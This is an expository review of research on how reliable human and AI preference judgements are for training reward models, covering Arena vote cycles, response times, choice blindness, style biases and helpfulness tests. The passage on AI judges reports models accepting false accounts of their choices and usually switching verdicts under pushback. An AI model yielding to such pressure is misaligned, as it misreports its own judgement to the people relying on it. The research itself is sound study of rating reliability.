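Researchers can look for the pattern in the three-answer example by adding the log odds from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. Here the sum is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.0. If a single score per answer explained the choices, the sum would be zero. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can reproduce is called the cyclic part.

Xing looked for it in votes from the public Chatbot Arena, treating whole models rather than single answers as the items. Xing dropped ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

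The cyclic share was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and fewer than 1 in 100 reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each model, and disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

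This is decent evidence that one score per model doesn't fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small. By the same measure, the cyclic share in the three-answer example is 31%. A small cyclic share could still swap the order of two closely matched models, but it makes large reversals unlikely.

The test also can't show that attention is the cause. As Xing acknowledges, the votes pool many prompts and voters, and pooling can create cycles even when everyone pays full attention. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Xing was also limited to the pairs of models that the site had chosen to show.

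A much larger follow-up gives some reason to doubt the attention account. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They reasoned that if limited attention caused the misfit, votes between models that are hard to tell apart should be closer to even than the scores imply. Instead, those votes were more lopsided. When two versions of the same model competed, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, relative to unrelated models. For different sizes of the same model, the figure was 1.26. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

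Their explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so the few differences stand out. This contradicts the idea that similarity makes raters miss differences. It fits the dripping tap example, where two similar lists are easy to compare. It is also consistent with Xing's equation, but gives it little support, because the equation lets *a* take any value for any pair and so could fit the opposite result too. The votes do show some sign that raters miss differences, since 44% of votes between versions of a model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models.

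Bakshi and colleagues corrected the leaderboard scores for relatedness and found that the ranking barely changed, with no pair of related models swapping places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the distorted pairs had little influence.

Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that reward models may be more exposed because their training pairs often contain two answers from the same language model. They tested this on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. The log odds for two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as large as expected, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone.

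### Timing the rater

If developers can't tell from choices alone whether the difference between two responses is small or the rater paid little attention, they need another measurement. Several researchers have proposed response time, which a website can easily record.

The idea rests on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. It describes a rater as collecting noisy evidence from moment to moment. The running total drifts towards the better answer at a speed v, which reflects the difference in value, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The rater chooses when the total reaches a boundary, at distance b on one side or the other. A cautious rater has a distant boundary and a hasty one has a near boundary. The model predicts both the choice and the time:

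> P(better answer chosen) = σ(2bv)
>
> average time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and tanh(bv) is close to bv when bv is small. The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model with a replaced by 2b. Choices therefore reveal only the product of caution b and difference v, but time depends on the two differently.

Suppose a cautious rater with b = 2 compares two close answers, with v = 0.05. The rater picks the better one 55% of the time and needs about 4 units of time on average. A hasty rater with b = 0.5 who faces a difference four times as large, with v = 0.2, also picks the better answer 55% of the time but needs only about 0.25 units, one-sixteenth as long.

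Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference of a group of anonymous raters, even if each rater makes only one choice. Choices alone can't, however many there are. The proof assumes that all raters are equally cautious, but the researchers warn that caution may vary between people and over time.

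In simple laboratory tasks, people take longer to choose when the options are harder to tell apart, as expected. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference on every trial. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). The response time added 0.035 bits, far more than the choice but still very little.

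The same experiment supports the idea that attention varies. A given difference affected the most sensitive participant's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive participant's. Differences in eyesight or effort could also explain this, and the equation doesn't distinguish between them and attention. People were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer, which might reflect a default or only mean that they had already begun to prefer it.

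Response time has also helped with real preferences, though sometimes only slightly. Echenique and colleagues used data on 98 people choosing between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Adding response times raised the similarity between the estimated preferences and the group average from about 0.994 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, found a larger gain in a study of food choices. Given 16 earlier choices by people outside the training data, their model predicted further choices with 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. They concede that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

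People can take in bars, snacks and sums of money at a glance, but a written answer may run to several paragraphs. Using response time to find the mistakes raters miss also has a deeper problem. In the drift-diffusion model, a large difference between two options speeds up the decision because the rater picks up evidence of it. A rater who reads carefully but never notices a fabricated citation picks up no such evidence, so the decision is slow and about equally likely to go either way, as it would be for two equally good answers. Although response time can help to separate hasty raters from careful ones, it probably can't distinguish a true tie from a flaw that careful raters overlook.

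*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train reward models on the relative strength of preferences. To avoid comparing quick readers with slow ones, it ranks choices by response time only within groups, such as choices by the same rater on texts of similar length. The reward model learns to score two answers further apart when the rater chose between them faster. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary reward model, but results from actual text annotation are discouraging.

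The researchers then tested response time as a signal of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters compared answers from language models, with four judgements of each pair. True preference strength is unknown there, so they used agreement among the four raters instead. Faster choices should have gone with stronger agreement, giving a negative correlation between response time and agreement. For the typical rater, the correlation was −0.08, and −0.05 after adjusting for text length. Response time had a correlation of +0.47 with text length, so it mostly reflected how much there was to read.

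As a result, the reward models trained with response times did worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, scoring 47.2% compared with 52.6%. Replacing the response times with random rankings gave 47.7%, so the real times were no more useful than random ones.

Response time could still be a useful signal for some text. The recorded times in MultiPref covered the whole task, including extra ratings and written justifications, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simpler task might give a clearer signal. But some developers, including NVIDIA, want those extra ratings and justifications. To measure decision time cleanly, those developers would need to record separately when the rater decides, which may be well before the rater finishes typing.

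Agreement between raters worked better than response time. When Kaufmann and colleagues used it instead, the score on RewardBench 2 rose to 55.6%, 3 points above the ordinary model. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement takes more work to collect because every pair needs several judgements, and it measures only how strongly raters respond to what they notice. If all four raters miss the same security flaw, they may all prefer the program that has it.

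## What sways a rater's choice

Reward models learn from whatever influences raters' choices, and raters can't always say what influenced them. Some researchers have studied these influences experimentally, by changing what raters see or asking them to choose again. Others have searched existing datasets for features that the preferred answers share.

### Swapping the answer after the choice

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) looked for choice blindness in people comparing chatbot answers.

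Fifty people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, each judged 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and had to justify choosing it. On four of the 20 trials, this page instead showed the other answer under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice, with no A or B label to reveal the swap. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

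One prompt was about why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw one that called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

Some participants remembered their original choice. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand. In 69 cases, participants described the answer they had originally chosen but didn't mention the swap. In 42, they described the swapped answer, and another 71 justifications were too vague to classify. Nine participants who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is therefore the share of swaps that nobody challenged, and some of the participants who didn't object had probably noticed something.

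The experiment shows that people keep poor track of their choices. It doesn't show that the first choice was wrong, because the swap came afterwards. A rater can pick the better answer for a good reason and remember it only vaguely a minute later. Wu argues that this poor tracking corrupts training data, but an ordinary labelling platform records the choice before anyone explains it, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Professional platforms also often keep both answers on the screen.

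The finding matters more for written reasons, which NVIDIA's raters must give with every choice. After a swap, about a fifth of participants' justifications fitted an answer they had rejected. People can evidently write a plausible reason from whatever text is in front of them, so the reasons in a dataset are weak evidence of why raters chose as they did.

Wu also found that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This figure doesn't depend on the swaps and may be more worrying for training. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its raters about 63% of the time. Many of these pairs may be near-ties, but a reward model still has to learn from them.

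### Training on reversed labels

Wu also tested how much harm unreliable labels do. He or she reversed the winner in a random share of the roughly 161,000 training comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, then trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The table gives results for the smaller model. The second column is calculated for a pair on which 73.1% of raters originally chose the same answer.

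| Labels reversed | What a 73.1% majority becomes | Fall in accuracy on untouched test pairs | Test pairs whose predicted winner changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.5% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 59.2% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Randomly reversing labels hardly changes accuracy at first, because it shrinks the majority for an answer but doesn't overturn it until half the labels are wrong. The gaps between scores shrink much sooner, which a developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice. The gaps halved when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for the smaller reward model and 33% for the larger one.

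Random reversals are the mildest kind of error, since they favour no kind of answer. Wu did far more damage by reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps than by reversing the 30% with the largest. Wu links this to choice blindness, arguing that weak preferences are easier to swap, but the evidence for that comes from AI judges rather than people.

With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality, but the reward model's scores still rose with answer length (rank correlation 0.39).

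Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels graded the selected answers. Selecting with a model trained on clean labels raised this grade by 0.335 points, but selecting with one trained on half-reversed labels didn't raise it at all. Yet every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as N grew. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of 16. So a rising reward isn't evidence that the answers are improving. The experiment can't show how much worse the answers were for users, because another reward model graded them.

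### Asking the same rater again

Raters disagree with one another on about 25% to 40% of pairs, and some of that disagreement may come from raters who would choose differently if asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew what they had wanted. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

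Participants preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the true overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

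If people lean equally strongly on every pair, a repeat rate of 68% means they pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, which would be like reversing a fifth of the labels at random. The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences for their main analysis, which left 291 pairs out of 821 judgements.

Over longer periods, raters can become harder to please without changing which answers they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only votes between models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated snapshots, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

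When the same two models were compared over time, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs of models that were compared often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

"Both are bad" votes rose even on prompts labeled as easy and in English, so harder prompts probably don't fully explain the increase. Chen and colleagues had to rely on these labels because they had no access to the text of the prompts. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, their best available sign of a single voter. People who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who arrived in 2023. Most likely, better models elsewhere had raised everyone's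 expectations.

A developer can pool choices from different months more safely than scores, because the meaning of a score changes over time. But a dataset that records only which answer won wouldn't show that users had grown less satisfied with both answers.

### Whether more time would help

If raters miss things because they hurry, judging more slowly should improve their choices. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The text was blurry until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could tell which words each person looked at and for how long.

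Readers often decided before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. Readers are therefore more likely to miss an error in the last paragraph than one in the first. When they reread, they usually ended on the answer they chose, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made.

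Raters didn't always reject an answer when they dwelt on one of its sentences. One prompt asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. A rater dwelt on an answer's remark that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, then chose that answer over one suggesting a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

Pairs of raters who disagreed read more slowly than pairs who agreed, averaging 338 milliseconds per word against 315. A difficult choice would both slow raters down and divide them, so this doesn't show that slow reading makes judgement worse. Both groups read almost the same share of the words.

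In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The task was not a preference comparison, but it had right answers to check people's judgments against. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. Across people, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy.

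After Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the design of the task, they found that people who took longer were more accurate. These people caught more of the AI's errors, but they also changed more figures that were already right. The researchers didn't assign anyone to work faster or slower, so more careful people may have both taken longer and been more accurate. A fair test would assign reading times at random and compare people's choices with a known right answer.

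Extra time also does little to make up for a lack of knowledge. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. People flagged fewer wrong figures when they also had to supply the right ones, which suggests that asking raters to explain each complaint can discourage complaints.

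### Showing raters evidence and critiques

Developers can also have an AI help raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine forms of such help at Google DeepMind. Participants checked whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, which is simpler than choosing between whole answers. The researchers focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact-checker was unsure about. On these, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and people working alone were right 69.3%.

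Only one form of help clearly raised accuracy. When people saw the AI's search results and the evidence it had quoted, but not its conclusion, they were right 73.3% of the time. They did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and about as well as without help on the others.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor misled people.

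By a later round, the same pool of participants had more practice, and evidence no longer helped them on the harder sentences. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them do worse. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice helped these participants more than any of the AI assistance did, although the researchers didn't set out to compare the two.

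Critiques of answers have also had mixed results. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find flaws, outperformed individual people in a 2024 study, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged a small language model's work on Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics. They were right 53.1% of the time when assessing its answers and 56.3% when assessing its critiques of those answers. In an English test with a larger model, people took an average of 22.4 minutes to answer the questions unaided and 15.5 minutes to assess the model's critiques of its answers. Critiques may therefore save time even when they add little accuracy.

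These results suggest that raters who provide preference data should see checkable evidence but not the AI's opinion. If they see the opinion, their choices may partly reflect it.

### AI judges in place of raters

Some developers use a language model instead of a human rater. Wu tried a version of the swap on fifteen models from eight companies. Each model picked an answer and explained why, and Wu then thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

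Unlike the human participants, the models still had their earlier replies in context, so comparing them with people isn't fair. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasons, four did significantly worse and six stayed almost perfect. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false accounts to accepting 51.7%.

Disagreement changed models' choices much more often than a false account of those choices did. When Wu correctly described a model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often. People also don't usually argue with an AI judge during training. The weakness matters most if the text being judged includes a request for a high mark, or if a developer asks the judge to confirm a verdict.

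AI judges often choose different answers from the people they replace. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given the user's stored memories picked the answer the user strongly preferred only 59.6% of the time. Ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. Both chose answers that drew on the user's personal details far more often than users did. When the researchers told models to personalise aggressively, users preferred the version without personal details by 49.3% to 34.6%.

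*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a panel of people who assessed research proposals. Some AI judges gave scores close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals differently. Claude Sonnet agreed with the panel about the best proposal 60% of the time. The AI judges were closest to the panel on detail and clarity, and further from it on novelty and feasibility.

### What people ask for and what they reward

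Developers could ask people what they want. Researchers can check this approach with PRISM, the dataset behind the earlier question about the South African president, because its participants said how much various qualities mattered to them before rating real answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 of these participants. Up to four models had answered each prompt, so the researchers could compare how the same person rated different answers to the same question.

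The survey covered seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, and the researchers built a rough automatic measure of each. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words. They also measured five features that were not in the survey, such as length, refusal language, and the use of lists and headings.

Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, with the other features and the model held constant. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.9 points, and refusal language lowered them by 2.1. Similarity to the prompt, the measure for "helpful and relevant", added 3.7 points, while cautious phrases, the measure for safety, added almost nothing. Together, the five features people weren't asked about explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the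 seven that measured their stated priorities.

Much of the apparent mismatch between people's stated priorities and their ratings comes from the automatic measures, so it is weak evidence that people don't know what they want. The count of numbers and capitalised words in an answer, for instance, had almost no relation to how factual participants found it. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, stated priorities modestly matched the ratings. People who cared more about creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to the models that others found creative. Because this comparison relies on averages over whole models, it can't show why someone preferred a particular answer.

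Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, but their ranking of the seven abstract qualities didn't predict this. A developer who wants to know whether a user likes short answers should therefore ask about length directly rather than about "helpfulness".

Personal information barely helped predict which answers someone would prefer. A general model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the best source of personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they liked long answers, but the typical participant held only six conversations, too few to measure one person's taste well.

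### Length and formatting in other datasets

Raters in other datasets show similar tastes. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model label which of two answers had more of a trait, such as length or politeness, and compared the labels with raters' choices. Their measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the choice. If one answer in every pair clearly has more of the trait, a strength of 0.30 means raters chose that answer 65% of the time.

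In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, the highest strengths were 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.16 for verbosity, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness. This doesn't show that voters care more about formatting than correctness. Strength depends on how often two answers differ in a trait as well as how much the difference matters, and answers probably differ in formatting more often than in correctness. The language model may also have missed some factual errors.

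Findeis and colleagues also used MultiPref, in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs. The researchers split the experts and the non-experts into two samples each, so each of these groups has two figures.

| The answer ... | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
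| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All three favoured long, structured answers, the experts least and the AI judge most. Experts may rely less on appearance because they can judge the content better, though the study can't confirm this. Replacing people with GPT-4 Turbo would have increased the influence of style.

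Studies of single features can mislead because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried to separate these features in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In a model that included formatting, length and language, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 52.6%. Greater length raised the odds by 8.3%, and lists had no clear effect of their own. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 16.8%, more than any kind of formatting.

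Bold text influenced votes less in longer conversations. It raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one question and by 3.1% when they voted after several. People may rely less on appearance after using a model for a while. But they chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

Arena operators can try to remove the effect of style from their rankings. LMArena, as Chatbot Arena later became known, introduced such an adjustment in 2024. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

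> log odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means measurable features such as length and the number of headings, each with its own coefficient γ. The operator estimates every γ together with the models' scores. A positive γ for bold text means answers with more bold win more often than the two models' scores predict. The operator then ranks the models by score alone, as if they all wrote in the same style.

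Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time and usually has one standard deviation more bold text. A's log odds of winning are then 0.20. With the French estimate for bold, γ is about 0.10, so about half of A's lead is attributed to style, and the adjusted scores imply that A would win only 52.4% of the time.

Model rankings depend heavily on which features are adjusted for. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a full adjustment for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the operator's own adjustment raised GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

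Such changes look plausible to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model, so the researchers looked for independent support by comparing the rankings with seven tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched all seven slightly less well than the raw ranking, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The fully adjusted ranking did worse on six of the seven. These tests don't measure helpfulness either, but they give no reason to think adjustment makes the ranking more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both rankings.

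### When style is part of the help

Style can help the reader, so a model that formats well would lose credit for useful work in a ranking that adjusts for style as a distraction. Someone following a recipe with wet hands is better off with numbered steps, and a one-line reply to a question about tenancy law probably leaves out something the tenant needs.

Several results fit this view. In the French votes, extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when answers were short but by only 6.3% when they were already long, as one would expect if voters wanted complete answers rather than long ones. The typical answer in PRISM had just 57 words, so participants' strong preference for length may also reflect a preference for complete answers. PRISM participants rewarded length more when the prompt was long, and they penalised refusal language less when the topic was controversial.

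Voters also seem to have cared whether the formatting suited the task. Code blocks raised a response's odds of being preferred by 13.1% for coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing tasks, although Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with simple, unvalidated keyword rules.

None of this proves that the preferences are sound. Higher-ranked models may use more formatting because they organise their material better, or they may rank higher because they use more formatting. The votes fit both explanations. Clear headings can also make a wrong answer easier to follow.

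The case for bias is stronger when raters get a factual question wrong than when they prefer something like bold text, which could be a reasonable taste. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. A similar test for length and formatting would give people the same content in different styles and measure how well they could use it.

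## Whether preferred answers help people more

A taste for clear headings or short answers is harmless, and even useful, if people do better with the answers they prefer. To check this, researchers have to record both people's expressed preference between two answers and how well people do when they use each one, but few studies do. Measures of help include the number of problems people solve, the time they take and the words they learn.

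### Choosing one plan and using another

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most direct tests. They built Planorama, a website where 126 people answered questions with the help of plans written by language models. Each plan listed steps, usually about three, that guided the user towards the answer without giving it away.

Half of the 300 questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that combine several facts, such as who built the castle named after the city where the author of *Species Plantarum* studied. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan, and corrected the faulty ones. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans meant to differ in strategy, detail or number of steps.

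Users saw a question with two plans for answering it and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the plans at random and showed its steps one at a time. Users had three minutes to answer, using a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia. Balepur and colleagues collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. About a third of users made no comparisons, and they did about as well as the others, so comparing the plans probably didn't affect the results.

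Randomly assigning plans to users is the design's main strength. If users had worked with the plans they chose, a plan could have looked helpful only because strong problem-solvers tended to choose it.

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because the first attempt would give away the answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore had to allow for differences in skill between the people who tried each plan. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person and the difficulty of each test item together. Here an item is a question with one of its plans:

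> P(correct on the first try) = σ(γ × (skill − difficulty))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the user's skill and the item's difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. The added number γ sets how sharply an item separates strong users from weak ones.

A similar formula predicts the logarithm of the time a user takes, which rises with difficulty and falls with skill. It uses only correct answers, since a quick failure doesn't indicate a good plan. Both formulas use the same difficulty value for each item, and the plan with the lower difficulty counts as the more helpful of the two for a question. The researchers also tried simple averages of accuracy and time and reached the same conclusions.

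### How often the choices were right

The table gives the share of questions on which each method picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would get 50%, and a tie counts as half.

| Method of picking the plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice of users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent that carried out both plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

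Users were barely better than chance at choosing the more helpful plan. The reward models did little better, although all of them had done well on a standard test of how often they agree with human preferences. In trivia, they matched users' choices 62.8% of the time on average but the more helpful plan only 51.9% of the time, as one would expect if they had learned what people like. In maths, the two averages were nearly equal, at 58.0% and 56.0%.

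The agent was used to test whether a model can stand in for the user, which matters for training on simulated outcomes. In trivia, its results were the best guide to which plan was better, but they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

Balepur and colleagues also checked whether people knew which plan suited them personally, even if the majority was wrong. They compared users who happened to receive the plan they had picked with users who received the other one, and found few differences in accuracy or speed.

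### A familiar method that went wrong

In one maths question, the user had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game. She scores 345 points in 15 games, and in each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-pointers.

The first plan works with totals. The free throws account for 60 points and the two-pointers for 150, which leaves 135 points. That makes 45 three-pointers over the season, or three per game. (The published version skips a step and goes straight to 45.) The second plan starts by dividing 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9 points, or three three-pointers.

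Both plans are correct, and most users picked the first. But only 30% of the people who used it got the right answer on their first try, while everyone who used the second did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose a familiar method, since people often learn to add things up before dividing. The first plan also involves larger numbers and an extra multiplication for each kind of shot, so there are more chances to make a mistake. This difficulty is easy to overlook until someone carries out the plan.

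In another case, the search tool made the preferred plan less helpful. A trivia question asked about the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works. One plan told users to find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five people who typed its wording into the search box landed on the page for a single film, *John Carter*, which didn't help. Everyone who used the first plan succeeded, compared with two thirds of those who used the second. A person comparing the two plans could hardly have predicted that search result.

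The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent to follow some of the least helpful plans. The most common cause was a correct step carried out badly. One user, told to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price, counted six letters. Checking that the plan was correct would not have caught this error.

Planorama's users preferred plans with fewer steps, unlike the chatbot voters who rewarded length. In trivia, shorter plans also produced better results. Users answering trivia questions also favoured plans that repeated words from the question, but this repetition had no clear link with success.

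### How much noise could hide

The low agreement rates of 52% and 56% may partly reflect noise in the measure of helpfulness. With 4,388 attempts across 600 plans, each plan was tried about seven times on average. Suppose one plan works for 80% of people and the other for 60%, and seven people try each. The better plan would have more successes only about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge who always picked the better plan would therefore agree with the measure 79% of the time, and one who picked it 60% of the time would agree 56% of the time, much like the users in trivia.

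The real labels could be better than this, because they also depend on speed, or worse, because many pairs of plans may differ by less than 20 points. With 150 questions of each kind, chance in which questions were selected could easily put either figure for users off by 8 points in either direction. Users may therefore do noticeably better than guessing, but these results are hard to reconcile with users usually being right.

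The paper's appendix gives little evidence about how reliable the labels are. Balepur and colleagues fitted their statistical model five times, and the same plan in each pair came out better every time. But all five runs used the same attempts by the same people, so this shows only that the calculation is stable. It would be more useful to split the users into two groups and check whether both groups' results favour the same plans, but the researchers do not report doing this. They did test the model on the last fifth of each user's attempts, and it predicted accuracy well but time much less well.

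They also report that the better plan in each pair beat the worse one by a clear margin, and take this as evidence that the plans really differed. But they used the same results to decide which plan was better. If two identical plans each worked 70% of the time and seven people tried each, the luckier plan would come out ahead by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

The comparison between users who got their chosen plan and users who didn't is more convincing, because it averages over many attempts and doesn't need a label for each plan. It is good evidence that getting the plan they chose helped users little on these questions. This may be because users were poor judges, or because most pairs contained two plans of about the same quality. The basketball example suggests that some large differences between plans were real, but the researchers found it by looking through the 129 questions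 on which most users had preferred the less helpful plan, and a search like that will also turn up differences that arose by chance.

The tasks are also narrow, since each took at most three minutes and had one right answer. More importantly, the plans could not contain the answer, and the researchers had already checked them for quality. In ordinary use, raters can often recognise a helpful reply because it contains a fact they know to be true, as with the name of the South African president. Planorama removed that clue, so its results probably apply best to advice, instructions and other text whose value depends on what happens when somebody follows it.

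### Learning words from flashcards

Some of the same researchers found a similar gap a year earlier. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a flashcard app in which 45 students learned difficult English words for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. A language model wrote two mnemonics for each word. A mnemonic for "benevolent" might link it to "benefit" and describe a kind boss who gives employees benefits.

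Students who got a word wrong saw one of its two mnemonics, rated it from 1 to 5, and were tested on the word again until they got it right. Students who got a word right saw both mnemonics and picked the one they thought would help them learn better. The app also counted how many turns students needed to learn a word with each mnemonic, so the study had two measures of expressed preference and one of learning.

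| What the researchers compared | Agreement on the better mnemonic | Pairs of mnemonics |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 |

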